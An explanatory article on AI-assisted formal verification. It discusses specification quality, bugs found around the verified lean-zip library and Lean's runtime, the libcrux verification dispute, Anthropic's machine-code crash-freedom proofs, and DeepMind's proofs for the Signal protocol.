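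Another way to avoid the difficulty of proof is to run the specification. In *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026) asked models to insert *checkpoint assertions*, conditions that should hold at a particular point in a program. One of their example programs merges overlapping time intervals, which works only if the intervals are sorted by start time. An assertion before the merging step can check this, and it fails if the program has sorted them by end time instead.

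They scored each assertion by running programs. Correctness was the share of tests on which the assertion held throughout a run of a correct program, counting only the tests that reached it. Completeness was the share of mutants that the assertion exposed, counting only those whose error could affect it. For example, an assertion that a list's length is at least 0 always holds, so it scores 100% on correctness and 0% on completeness.

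On 150 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, assertions written by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 0.63 for correctness and 0.26 for completeness. Some failed on correct programs, and the average assertion let through about three quarters of the faulty ones. After the model was trained on assertions that held in every test of a correct program and exposed at least 90 per cent of the relevant mutants, its scores rose to 0.81 and 0.68. The model dates from 2024, so the improvement is more informative than the starting scores. Tan rewarded verification alone, whereas this training data also had to meet a standard for completeness, and completeness improved more than correctness.

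### What only the user knows

Mutants show which programs a specification accepts or rejects, but they can't be used to determine which program is right. According to *Validating Autoformalized Specifications*, a tool can compare two formulas but can't compare a formula with an intention, because only the user knows the intention. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) concludes that the user has to check the specification, so it must be in a language close enough to English for the user to read.

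Reviewers cannot always tell by reading whether a formal specification matches its English description. Two members of Fan and colleagues' team judged this independently for 909 cases and disagreed on more than 275, largely because the English was ambiguous. Both knew the specification language well, so better training in it would not have resolved these disagreements.

Concrete examples can resolve some ambiguities in what a program should do. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes a function called `remove_duplicates` that should turn [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] into [1, 3, 4]. Many programmers would expect [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of the 2. The function's name is consistent with both results, but a user who knows no logic can show which one is intended by providing the example.

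A verifier can use such examples to test a specification. For `largest`, a short test can call the method on [3, 5, 2] and assert that the result is 1. Dafny checks the assertion using only the method's postcondition. If the postcondition requires only a valid index, Dafny cannot rule out 0 or 2, so it rejects the test even if the method's body is correct. A negative test, such as a call with an empty array, should fail. If Dafny accepts that call, the precondition is too weak.

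*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) applied this to 110 Dafny programs. In several attempts, the body verified and only the tests showed that the postcondition was wrong. In the end, 106 of the 110 generated specifications were logically equivalent to expert-written ones. This is much better than the 28 per cent in Rocq, though the two studies used different languages and measures. For four programs the precondition was too weak or the postcondition too strong, and Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four after negative tests exposed the problem.

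The tests still depend on somebody thinking of the right inputs. A certificate of weakness can help by supplying an input for which the specification allows two answers. A tool could show the auctioneer the bids [3, 5, 5] and ask whether bidder 1 or bidder 2 should win, which is easier to answer than whether a formula with two quantifiers is right. This method would miss specifications that are wrong but unambiguous. The postcondition r = 0, for example, allows exactly one answer for every array, so a search for ambiguous inputs would find none. The auctioneer would notice the error only after seeing a wrong result, such as a bid of 3 winning against a bid of 5.

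## Bugs found around a verified compression library

Early in 2026 Kim Morrison, an engineer at the non-profit organisation that develops Lean, had AI agents rewrite zlib, a widely used C library for lossless data compression. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, writes in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that the agents ran on Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model. They wrote a readable Lean version of the library, ran zlib's existing test suite on it, and then stated and proved theorems about it. They also began a faster version, to be proved equivalent to the first. De Moura writes that the agents needed minimal human guidance, although he told The Peterman Post that Morrison had started them off with "a very complicated prompt".

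### The round-trip theorem

With the function names shortened, the main theorem about the new library, lean-zip, was originally:

```
theorem roundtrip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (hsize : data.size < 1024 * 1024 * 1024) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

The first line makes the theorem cover every array of bytes and every compression level. The second is a precondition that limits the data to less than one gigabyte. In the last line, `.ok data` means the decompressor finishes without reporting an error and returns exactly the original bytes.

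The size limit comes from the proof, not from compression itself. A recursive function can satisfy Lean's termination check by using a counter, called *fuel*, that falls with every call. When the fuel runs out, the function stops with an error. According to de Moura, the agents picked a limit that guaranteed enough fuel to finish the proof, and a human engineer would probably have removed it. In a June 2026 presentation, Lean's developers showed a newer version in which the caller chooses a maximum output size and the theorem covers all data up to that size.

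The theorem would hold for all data at every compression level even if `compress` and `decompress` both returned their input unchanged. Those functions would save no space and couldn't read a file from any other program. The theorem also covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, whereas a web browser decompresses data from other compressors or from attackers.

De Moura mentions two more theorems, one for DEFLATE, the compression method zlib uses, and one for gzip, a file format that wraps DEFLATE data. Both are round-trip theorems, so functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy them too. The main published evidence that lean-zip handles real zlib files is that it passed zlib's test suite, which covers a finite number of cases.

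A stronger theorem would compare the code with an independent description of the file format. Senjak (2018) wrote a formal version of the DEFLATE standard in Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq, and proved that a compressor and a decompressor are inverses. A compressor that copies its input could not be proved correct against that standard, because ordinary text is not valid DEFLATE data. However, the standard itself is written in English, so nobody can prove that a formal version is faithful to it. Senjak therefore tested his on real files.

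*Lean 4 Roundtrip Proof Patterns*, an unsigned guide for coding agents that does not mention lean-zip, describes a similar approach in Lean. The reference is a simple decoder that reads one bit marking whether a block is the last, two bits for the block's type, and then the contents. The proofs show that the fast compressor's output is in the format this decoder reads, followed by fewer than eight bits of padding. Someone would still have to check the simple decoder against the standard, but it is much shorter than the fast one.

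### 105.8 million fuzzing runs

*Fuzzing* means running a program on huge numbers of machine-generated inputs and watching for crashes. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Kiran Gopinathan (2026) describes fuzzing lean-zip with a Claude agent. He first removed the theorems and documentation, because he thought the agent might give up early if it knew the code was verified. He also removed the parts that call the original C library, leaving only Lean code.

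The agent launched 16 fuzzers, which ran for about 19 hours. They covered six entry points: extracting ZIP, tar and compressed tar archives, decompressing gzip and raw DEFLATE data, and compressing. The agent also built versions of the program that detect invalid memory use and undefined behaviour, and handwrote 48 files imitating past attacks on zlib. In 105,823,818 runs, it found four inputs that crashed the program. None of the crashes came from a memory error in lean-zip's own code.

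That is a good result for a program that reads untrusted files. By comparison, zlib's home page, *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library*, lists several memory errors fixed in the C code in 2026. One function could write up to 8 megabytes past the end of a 32-kilobyte buffer.

The lack of memory errors in lean-zip's own code is due more to Lean as a programming language than to the round-trip theorem. Most fuzzing inputs are damaged files, which the theorem does not cover. The part of lean-zip that reads archives has no theorems at all, and it had no memory errors of its own either, because Lean prevents them in all ordinary code. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) gives an example from a decoder for Zstandard, a newer compression format. To read the first byte of a block, the programmer can give Lean a proof that the block is not empty. Here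 the proof follows from a short lemma that blocks of this type contain exactly one byte. The tools in Gopinathan's test also looked for crashes and invalid memory use, so they could have missed a decoder that returned the wrong bytes.

The most serious bug was in Lean's *runtime*, the C++ code that reserves memory and reads files for every Lean program. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, of which the first 24 hold information about the array. It calculates the sum in 64 bits and therefore keeps only the remainder after division by 2⁶⁴. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest possible value,

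24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23,

and the remainder is 23. The runtime reserves 23 bytes, which is not even enough for the 24 bytes of information, and then copies up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes from the file into the array. The very first of them lands outside the reserved memory. The sum wraps in this way for the 24 largest values of n and for no others. It is the same mistake as in the C program that reserved n × 16 bytes for its records, except that here it was underneath a proof.

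A 156-byte ZIP file triggered the overflow. The file's header includes the compressed size of its contents, and Gopinathan's agent had set this to 2⁶⁴ − 1. Lean-zip's archive parser passed the number to the runtime without checking it against the file's size.

The same omission caused the second bug. If the header gives a size of several exabytes (millions of terabytes), the sum does not wrap, but the program crashes because no computer has that much memory. The standard `unzip` program avoids this by checking the size first.

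Gopinathan reported that the overflow affected every version of Lean 4. An attacker could exploit it only by making a program request almost 2⁶⁴ bytes, which was possible with the archive parser. Lean's release notes for version 4.28.1, dated 14 April 2026, include a fix. The runtime now checks the arithmetic wherever it reserves memory, and an oversized request causes an out-of-memory error. This prevents the program from overwriting memory, but the program can still fail if its parser doesn't validate the header.

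Gopinathan compares his findings with the 2011 tests of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves like the source. Yang and colleagues generated random C programs with their tool Csmith, compiled each one with several compilers, and compared the compiled programs' outputs. They found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes. These tests checked the proved property more directly than the fuzzing of lean-zip did, because CompCert's theorem is about what compiled programs compute.

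### The layers beneath the theorem

The runtime is one of several layers that have to work correctly before lean-zip's theorem is true of the program that a user runs.

| Layer | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|
| Kernel | It accepts only valid proofs |
| Compiler | The executable computes the same function as the Lean definition |
| Runtime | It reserves memory, frees it and reads files correctly |
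| Foreign code | Libraries in other languages do what their Lean declarations state |
| Operating system | It keeps files and memory as the program left them |
| Hardware | The processor and memory chips work as documented |

In *Why Lean?* (2026), an April talk about a project to verify the Signal messaging protocol, de Moura told his audience that they "only need to trust the small kernel", and presented the lean-zip theorem on the next slide. He is right about the theorem, which concerns two mathematical functions. Programmers have written independent kernels in C++, Rust and Lean, so a mistake in one is likely to make its results differ from the others'. But none of these kernels checks the C++ function that reserved 23 bytes. A user who wants the program to return the right data has to trust the other five layers too.

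Lean's compiler translates definitions into C, and an ordinary C compiler then produces the executable. Some Lean proofs rely on the compiler being correct, as well as the kernel. *Two-Colour Zig-Zag Numberlink on Rectangles* (2026), which verifies an algorithm for a puzzle, has 154 theorems that Lean established by running compiled code instead of having the kernel check each step. In such proofs, a compiler bug could make Lean accept a false statement.

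Several projects have tried to reduce this dependence. SampCert, a library for adding random noise to private data, replaces Lean's compiler with its own translator, which users must then trust. *A Deflate-like compressor in HOL* (Carlsson and Rönning, 2022) set out to produce verified executables of a compressor with CakeML, a compiler that has its own correctness proof. AI agents have since made such compilers easier to maintain. In *CompCert4Lean* (2026), agents moved CompCert from Rocq to Lean in six weeks. An agent then worked on the Lean version for 24 hours, keeping its full correctness theorem throughout, and made 29 small compiled programs run 11.7 per cent faster on average.

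Another approach is to prove properties of the existing C code directly, which avoids Lean's compiler and runtime. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) did this for 22 functions of liblzma, another compression library. Agents wrote the proofs and people approved the specifications. The work also exposed undefined behaviour in the original code on empty input. The proofs hold only if callers respect each function's precondition and the other functions it calls behave as assumed.

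The lean-zip library also offers *bindings*, which let a Lean program call the C versions of zlib and Zstandard. This foreign code is a risk because the theorem does not apply to it, and a programmer who uses the bindings is exposed to its bugs. Gopinathan's test did not cover the bindings because he had removed them.

The *lean-zip* documentation describes a problem at the file-system level. To extract an archive, the library creates a folder and then writes files into it. Between the two steps, another user of the same computer can replace the folder with a link to another location, and the files are written there instead. Preventing this requires operating-system calls that Lean's standard library does not provide. A proof that assumes the file system stays unchanged between the two steps would not rule out this attack.

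Hardware faults are rarer, but the theorem can't rule them out either. If a memory chip flips one bit of the compressed data, the decompressor no longer receives the output of `compress`.

### Memory, time and secrets

Even with all six layers working, Lean's logic doesn't account for the memory or time a computation uses. A definition in Lean is a mathematical function, which has a result for every input. The round-trip theorem holds for 900 megabytes of data, but on a computer with 512 megabytes of free memory the program may crash before it returns anything. Attackers cause such crashes with small files that expand enormously. Lean-zip lets callers limit the output when they decompress a file in one call. According to its documentation, decompression piece by piece had no such limit, so callers had to track the total output size themselves.

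A program's running time can change a great deal without affecting any proof about its result. When a Lean program changes one element of an array, Lean overwrites the element in place if nothing else in the program refers to that array. Otherwise it copies the whole array first, which takes longer but gives the same result. ImperialViolet warns that a small edit can leave an inconspicuous second reference and ruin the program's speed. A loop that fills an array of a million bytes and copies it at every step moves about 10¹² bytes instead of 10⁶.

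A few researchers want to prove limits on running time but lack the means. The puzzle algorithm in *Two-Colour Zig-Zag Numberlink on Rectangles* runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the puzzle's size. The correctness proof is in Lean, but the running-time argument is not, because Lean has no standard way to count a program's steps without rewriting the program for a Turing machine.

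Slow software is usually just a nuisance, but in cryptography differences in timing can reveal secrets. Suppose a server checks a 16-byte authentication code that only the holder of a secret key can calculate. Here are two ways to compare the code it received, a, with the correct one, b:

```
function early(a, b):
    for i from 0 to 15:
        if a[i] != b[i]: return false
    return true

function steady(a, b):
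    d = 0
    for i from 0 to 15:
        d = d | (a[i] ^ b[i])
    return d == 0
```

The first function stops at the first wrong byte. An attacker who can time it precisely can try all 256 values for the first byte, keep the one that takes slightly longer to fail, and repeat this for each remaining byte. That takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 attempts, while guessing the whole code at once could take up to 2¹²⁸. In the second function, `^` finds the bits in which two bytes differ and `|` accumulates them, so the loop always examines all 16 bytes, which cryptographers call *constant-time* code.

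Both functions return the same answer for every a and b, so they are equal in Lean's logic, and anything provable about one is provable about the other. Therefore, no theorem about the functions themselves can express that the second is safe and the first is not. De Moura uses constant-time code as an example of what proofs could guarantee, and acknowledges that this needs special languages that model timing.

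A compiler can also replace constant-time source code with a faster version that branches on the secret. Bhargavan writes that Cryspen's cryptographic library, libcrux, shares this problem with other libraries written in high-level languages. Its developers follow strict coding rules to reduce the risk, but they do not prove that the compiled program is free of timing leaks, which would require analysing the binary.

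### The dispute over libcrux

Libcrux was also at the centre of an argument in February 2026 about what "verified" covers. Cryspen writes much of the library in Rust and uses a tool called hax to translate it into F*, a proof language. In November 2025, a user had reported that the same starting value produced different keys and signatures on different computers. The cause was a hand-written substitute for a processor instruction that some ARM chips lack. Nobody had verified the substitute, which passed the wrong arguments.

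Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026), from a company that audits cryptographic software, reported further flaws in libcrux and related libraries. One library numbered its messages with a 32-bit counter, which would return to 0 after about 4.3 billion messages and reuse old values. With the encryption methods involved, this reuse can let an attacker read or forge messages. The same library also skipped a check that the standard requires, so an attacker could force two parties to use a predictable key. In another case, a verified decryption function correctly returned an error for a damaged message, but the unverified code around it then crashed.

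A verifier such as Verus would have found the counter flaw if anyone had applied it to that code, because it rejects any addition that might overflow. Symbolic Software was therefore too generous to Cryspen when it included the counter among the bugs that verification is not designed to catch.

Bhargavan, who had written the faulty substitute, replied a week later. He discussed two of the bugs, both in unverified code, and wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified parts. He pointed to the same pattern in HACL*, an older library he helped build. Its tools generate 135,000 lines of code from verified sources and add 1,800 lines of unverified C. Most of the bugs that users found over nine years were in those 1,800 lines. The team also found mistakes in its specifications twice, and had to change both the code and the proofs.

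Symbolic Software took the statement about verified code as a challenge. In *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (CE Labs is its name for Cryspen), it reported two wrong specifications and one false lemma in libcrux's implementation of ML-KEM, a key-exchange standard meant to resist quantum computers.

One of the specifications contained a rounding error. ML-KEM shortens numbers between 0 and 3,328 to d bits. It later scales a shortened number x back up by multiplying it by 3,329, dividing by 2ᵈ and rounding to the nearest integer. The usual way to round is to add half the divisor, here 2ᵈ⁻¹, before dividing and discarding the remainder. The specification added 1,664 instead, which is right for the shortening step, where the divisor is 3,329. For d = 4 and x = 1, with remainders discarded, the specification gives (3,329 + 1,664) / 16 = 312, while the correct result is (3,329 + 8) / 16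 = 208.

The Rust code used the correct formula, so users got the right results. An attempt to prove that this code meets the specification would have failed and exposed the mistake. According to Symbolic Software, nobody noticed because the build settings made F* accept the proofs for that module without checking them. The false lemma, which stated that 12-bit numbers fit into a single bit, survived in the same way, in a file that Cryspen's documentation listed as fully verified.

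Whether these errors count against Bhargavan's statement depends on what "verified code" means. No machine was checking these proofs, so "bugs in verified code" describes the errors poorly. But Cryspen's documentation listed those parts of the library as verified, and by that standard, verified parts did contain mistakes. The mistakes were in specifications and proofs, not in the code that users run.

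*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), Symbolic Software's longer paper on the case, raised the count to thirteen flaws by June. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in Signal, and four were in specifications or proofs. Kobeissi also found the same kinds of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library. The two projects differed considerably in how clearly they documented the limits of their proofs and in whether their automatic builds ran the proofs.

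## Crash-freedom proofs for 123 open-source libraries

The worst bug in the lean-zip test was in Lean's runtime, which the round-trip theorem did not cover. A proof about the complete compiled program leaves fewer such gaps, because it concerns the instructions the processor executes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents such proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team worked with Theorem, a formal verification company, and had Claude prove that the libraries' compiled code does not crash under stated conditions. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes more than 1,000 open-source projects. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points, the places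 where a fuzz test calls into a library.

### From a fuzz test to a claim about all inputs

A fuzz test is a short program that takes a string of bytes from the fuzzer and passes it to the library. A test for `largest` might look like this in C, with each byte serving as one element of the array:

```
int test(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    if (size == 0) return 0;
    size_t r = largest(data, size);
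    assert(r < size);
    return 0;
}
```

The fuzzer calls `test` on one byte string after another and reports any that crash the program. The assertion crashes the program if r is not a valid index, so the fuzzer reports those inputs too. Whoever wrote the test has already decided which inputs the function must handle and which outcomes are failures, and a specification needs much the same information.

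Suppose P is the compiled test program. Fuzzing establishes that P exits normally on each input the fuzzer tried. The theorem has the same form but covers every input up to a size limit:

for every byte string d shorter than 64 MB, P exits normally when it runs on d.

EconoTimes explains that a normal exit rules out a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Taken literally, it also rules out an endless loop, since a program stuck in one never exits. The property must list memory-safety errors separately because they do not always cause a crash. A program that writes one byte past the end of an array may corrupt adjacent data and keep running.

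How much the theorem establishes depends on the assertions in the test. The version of `largest` with the comparison reversed passes the test above, because it always returns a valid index. One more line would catch it:

```
for (size_t i = 0; i < size; i++) assert(data[i] <= data[r]);
```

With this line, proving that the test never crashes also proves the full postcondition for byte arrays within the size limit. Similarly, a test for a compression library can compress its input, decompress the result and assert that the output equals the original input, so proving that the test never crashes also proves the round-trip property. But many fuzz tests discard the library's result, and proofs for those tests rule out only crashes and memory errors.

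Starting from existing tests saves work and reduces one of the risks of automatic specification. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, points out that someone must write a formal specification before an AI system can prove anything about an application. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that specifications automated with AI can give developers a false sense of security, according to Inc. Russia. Claude translated the fuzz tests into formal specifications, but programmers had already written the tests for another purpose, so a model could not make them easier to satisfy. The theorem can still be useless if the test is poor. For example, a test that always returned before calling the library would give a true theorem that showed nothing about the library.

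### Proofs about machine instructions

Anthropic and Theorem stated the properties for programs compiled for RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. Because the proofs are about compiled code, they don't depend on the compiler being correct, and one mathematical description of the processor can be used for libraries in any compiled language. This description is fairly short because RISC-V's basic set has only a few dozen instructions, while the x86 processors in most servers have well over a thousand.

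Machine code contains no arrays, only addresses, which makes even simple proofs more laborious. This RISC-V loop adds up the bytes in a buffer:

```
loop: lbu  t0, 0(a0)      # read the byte at address a0
      add  t1, t1, t0     # add it to the total
      addi a0, a0, 1      # move to the next address
      bne  a0, a1, loop   # repeat unless a0 equals a1
```

The *registers* a0, a1, t0 and t1 are storage slots inside the processor. Suppose the buffer holds n bytes and begins at address p, so a0 starts at p and a1 is p + n. To prove that the loop never reads outside the buffer, we can use the invariant p ≤ a0 < p + n, which must hold whenever the processor reaches the first instruction.

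If the invariant holds, the read is inside the buffer. The third instruction then raises a0 by 1, so a0 is at most p + n. The fourth jumps back only if a0 differs from p + n, so a0 is still below p + n after the jump and the invariant holds again. The loop also stops, because p + n − a0 falls by 1 on each pass.

The invariant holds at the start only if n is greater than 0. With an empty buffer, the first instruction reads a byte outside the buffer. Then a0 moves past a1, and the loop keeps reading until it reaches an address the program isn't allowed to access. A proof of the whole program must therefore show that earlier code rejects an empty buffer. If no such code exists, the proof attempt has revealed a bug.

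Claude wrote its proofs in Rocq, whose kernel checked them against the stated properties. They average about 750,000 lines per entry point, based on the total in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (Smith, 2026). That is nearly four times the length of the whole 2009 proof of seL4, although that proof established a much stronger property than crash-freedom. Line counts are a poor measure of difficulty, because a model can write out thousands of similar steps that a person would condense into one lemma.

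Claude did not succeed on every target. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the specifications it could not prove, some of the finished proofs, and the trusted components that were not yet public. It also reports that Anthropic has invited others to check the work. An unproved specification leaves open whether the program can crash, as with the theorems about translated Rust programs that EasyProver left unresolved. The 123 libraries are at most about an eighth of the projects in OSS-Fuzz, so the success rate for the rest could be quite different.

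### Bugs in the image decoder and other libraries

When a proof attempt gets stuck, either the proof needs a better invariant or some input breaks the program. Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and RBC-Ukraine describes several. In one library, a counter used during decompression could *underflow*, or fall below its minimum, and cause a write outside the permitted memory. For example, if an unsigned 32-bit counter records 3 bytes of free space and the program subtracts 4, the counter wraps round to 4,294,967,295. The program then behaves as though it had about 4 GB of free space.

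A flaw in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzzers rarely try such large inputs, because they can run thousands of short ones in the time one long one takes. The widely used fuzzer libFuzzer also stops any run that needs more than 2 GB by default. Some faults can occur only at this scale. For example, a decoder that expands each byte of a 64 MB file (2²⁶ bytes) into 32 bytes needs 2³¹ bytes, which is one more than the largest signed 32-bit integer. If the decoder stores the size in such an integer, it gets a wrong value.

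This flaw also shows how much the size limit in a theorem matters. A proof for inputs under 1 MB could have succeeded on the faulty decoder. Likewise, a proof with the 64 MB limit does not rule out bugs that need a larger file.

A third bug, a read outside the permitted range, depended on the order of operations on *file descriptors*, the numbers a program uses to refer to its open files. A fuzzer that varies only a file's contents may never produce an order that triggers the bug. Claude also found a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files.

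Claude repaired bugs and then wrote new proofs for the repaired programs. Even a one-line repair can make the compiler choose different registers or move later instructions to new addresses, so a proof about the old binary may not apply to the new one. The new proof gives no guarantee to people who still use the original version. The proofs Anthropic is publishing include those for targets that needed no changes, and these apply to the maintainers' original code.

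### Conditions on the guarantee

The proofs treat each program as a *statically linked* binary, a single file that includes all the library code the program uses, so the proof can cover all of that code. Most Linux programs instead load shared libraries when they start, and a user's computer may have different versions of those libraries from the ones in the proof.

The proofs also assume a single thread, a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of Linux. So they don't cover programs where two threads use the same library at once. If the real operating system behaves differently from the model, for example by returning an error code the model leaves out, the program may crash despite the proof.

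Most users run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, for which the compiler produces different instructions than for RISC-V. Dividing an integer by zero crashes a program on x86, but on RISC-V the processor returns a number with every bit set and continues. A proof of crash-freedom on RISC-V could therefore succeed for a program that crashes on x86, unless the test or the compiler adds a check for zero. The C type `char` causes a similar problem. On RISC-V Linux its values normally range from 0 to 255, so a program can safely use it as an index into a table of 256 entries. On x86 Linux they normally range from −128 to 127, so the byte 200 becomes −56 and the same program reads memory before the start of the table.

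The theorem covers one run of one test on one input. The 123 libraries have 239 entry points, about two per library, and the proof does not cover any function that these tests never call or any option that they never switch on. A decoder that leaks a little memory with each image can also exit normally in every test run, yet eventually exhaust the memory of a server that decodes millions of images without restarting.

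Will Wilson, the head of the software-testing company Antithesis, said his company spent millions of dollars on formal verification of its own code and then found further flaws through its own tests, according to Inc. Russia. Wilson sells an alternative to verification, but his account is consistent with the bugs that users found around the verified parts of HACL* and libcrux.

### Twenty-one logic bugs

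One of the bugs that RBC-Ukraine lists let an attacker bypass a restriction on loading files. A program can load a forbidden file without crashing, so a proof of crash-freedom could succeed with this bug still in place. Crash-freedom is also much weaker than the security properties that *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proved about the machine code of the Signal messaging library.

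An image decoder can likewise return the wrong picture without crashing. The PNG format often stores the difference between a pixel and its neighbour instead of the pixel's own value. Suppose the stored difference is 5, the pixel to the left is 100 and the pixel above is 40. If the file specifies the left neighbour, the correct value is 105. A decoder that uses the pixel above by mistake returns 45. Both results are valid pixel values, and the decoder is allowed to read both neighbours from memory.

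Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines *logic bugs* as behaviour that conflicts with a program's invariants, the implicit rules for how it should work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws in macOS, Linux and Rust* describes how the researchers tested four ways of finding such bugs with Claude Mythos 5. They chose 21 known bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026: nine in the database SQLite, eight in the image library image-png, three in the compression library zstd and one in the compressor Brotli.

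The model received the unrepaired source code and could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each of three runs per bug. A bug counted as found if any input gave different results in the repaired and unrepaired versions. In half of the trials, the researchers also told the model which rule the program broke.

| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
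| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with a model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution directed by a model | 0 | 13, of which the tool confirmed 2 |

*Symbolic execution* runs a program with unknowns in place of its inputs and uses a solver to find values that make the program take each path. The model found the 13 bugs in the last row by reading the source code, so they are better evidence for code review than for symbolic execution.

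Fuzzing and symbolic execution can explore many runs of a program, but they need a way to recognise a faulty run. A crash is easy to detect automatically, but a pixel value of 45 is wrong only under a rule about which neighbour to use. Even with that rule, fuzzing found just one bug, so it must also have had trouble reaching inputs that expose bugs.

In an informal correctness proof, the model writes an argument in ordinary language that the code obeys its rules, and a step it cannot justify may point to a bug. No kernel checks the argument. This does little harm when the aim is to find bugs, because running the submitted input shows whether a suspected bug is real. It matters much more when the model concludes that the code is correct, because one unnoticed mistake in the argument could hide a bug. Without the rule, for example, the same method found eight bugs but missed the other 13.

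Stating the rule raised the score for informal proofs from 8 to 21 and for code review from 11 to 20. The model could evidently follow the code well enough to find nearly all the bugs once it knew what to look for. The researchers describe "forming the hypothesis given only the source code" as a continuing challenge. These scores probably overstate how much writing a specification helps in practice, though. The researchers supplied the rule that each bug broke, but a programmer with an unknown bug would have to write many rules without knowing which one mattered. A written rule can also serve as an assertion in a fuzz test, and a proof of crash-freedom for that test would then cover the rule.

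Newer models did better without the rule. In code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of this improvement may come from memory. According to Help Net Security, in recall tests without source code, Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten bugs disclosed by the end of 2024. But memory cannot explain all of Mythos 5.2's success, because it found five of the nine bugs that no model recognised, compared with ten of the other 12.

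The researchers also used informal proofs to find new bugs in two static checkers. They found several dozen type-safety problems in the Rust compiler, one of which let a program written entirely in safe Rust read memory it had already released. Rust's type system is supposed to prevent this, so the compiler was unsound. They also found more than 100 bugs in Linux's eBPF verifier, which checks whether small programs from users can run safely inside the kernel.

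## Machine-code proofs for the Signal protocol

Proving that a messaging library never crashes does not show that its messages stay secret, because it could still encrypt every message with a key that an attacker can guess. A proof of secrecy requires a formal definition of what it means for a message to stay secret, and must show that the code meets that definition. On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind announced such a proof for the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. Agents running on the model Gemini 4 Carbon wrote the proofs within a new system called AlphaProof Code. The proofs are about the AArch64 machine code of *libsignal*, the library that implements the protocol. AArch64 is the 64-bit Arm instruction set that almost all phones use.

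The work took four weeks. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe it as the first formal verification, by any method, of the implementation of a widely deployed protocol like this one. Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026) reports that they had a head start because Signal had already verified smaller parts of its code. One of these was the core of its newest code for changing keys. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes proofs that rerun whenever Signal's engineers edit that code and warn them if an edit could make the program stop with an error.

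### Secrecy before and after a break-in

Signal uses a new key for every message. Each phone holds a *chain key* c, and a one-way function F, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, produces the keys:

message key mᵢ = F(cᵢ, 1)

next chain key cᵢ₊₁ = F(cᵢ, 2)

The phone deletes each key after using it. Suppose a thief copies all the keys on the phone after ten messages. The thief gets c₁₁ and can calculate m₁₁ and every later key in the chain. But calculating m₁₀ would require running F backwards, so the first ten messages stay secret even if the thief recorded them in encrypted form. Cryptographers call this *forward secrecy*. It protects messages in transit, but not copies of the text still stored on the phone.

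To protect later messages, the two phones regularly add a new secret to the chain. Each phone picks a random number and sends the other a value calculated from it. Both can then work out the same shared secret, but an eavesdropper who sees only the two values cannot. After that, the stolen c₁₁ is not enough to read new messages. *APQKE-DR* (2026), which analyses a similar design, states that secrecy returns only if the attacker does not learn the new shared secret. The new secret therefore stops a thief who copied the keys once and no longer has access to the phone, but not spyware that is still on it, which reads the new secret and the messages on the screen.

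A large quantum computer could calculate this kind of shared secret from the two public values. Signal's current method, the *Triple Ratchet*, therefore mixes in further secrets from a scheme designed to resist quantum computers. A separate procedure, PQXDH, sets up the first shared secret, even if the recipient is offline. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, PQXDH's published specification includes confidentiality against quantum computers, but mutual authentication still depends on an older assumption. Messages recorded today should stay secret from a future quantum computer, but an attacker who already had one might be able to impersonate a user. DeepMind's proofs cover both PQXDH and the Triple Ratchet.

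### From Arm instructions to a security theorem

The agents began with a Lean model of the machine. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* lists what it describes: AArch64 instructions, registers, memory, system calls and Linux processes. In a model of this kind, each instruction is a function from one state of the machine to the next. Take this one, which a compiler might produce for code that numbers messages:

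```
add w8, w8, #1
```

The instruction adds 1 to the lower 32 bits of a register, keeps the lower 32 bits of the sum and sets the upper half of the register to 0. The processor then moves on to the next instruction, and all other registers and memory stay the same.

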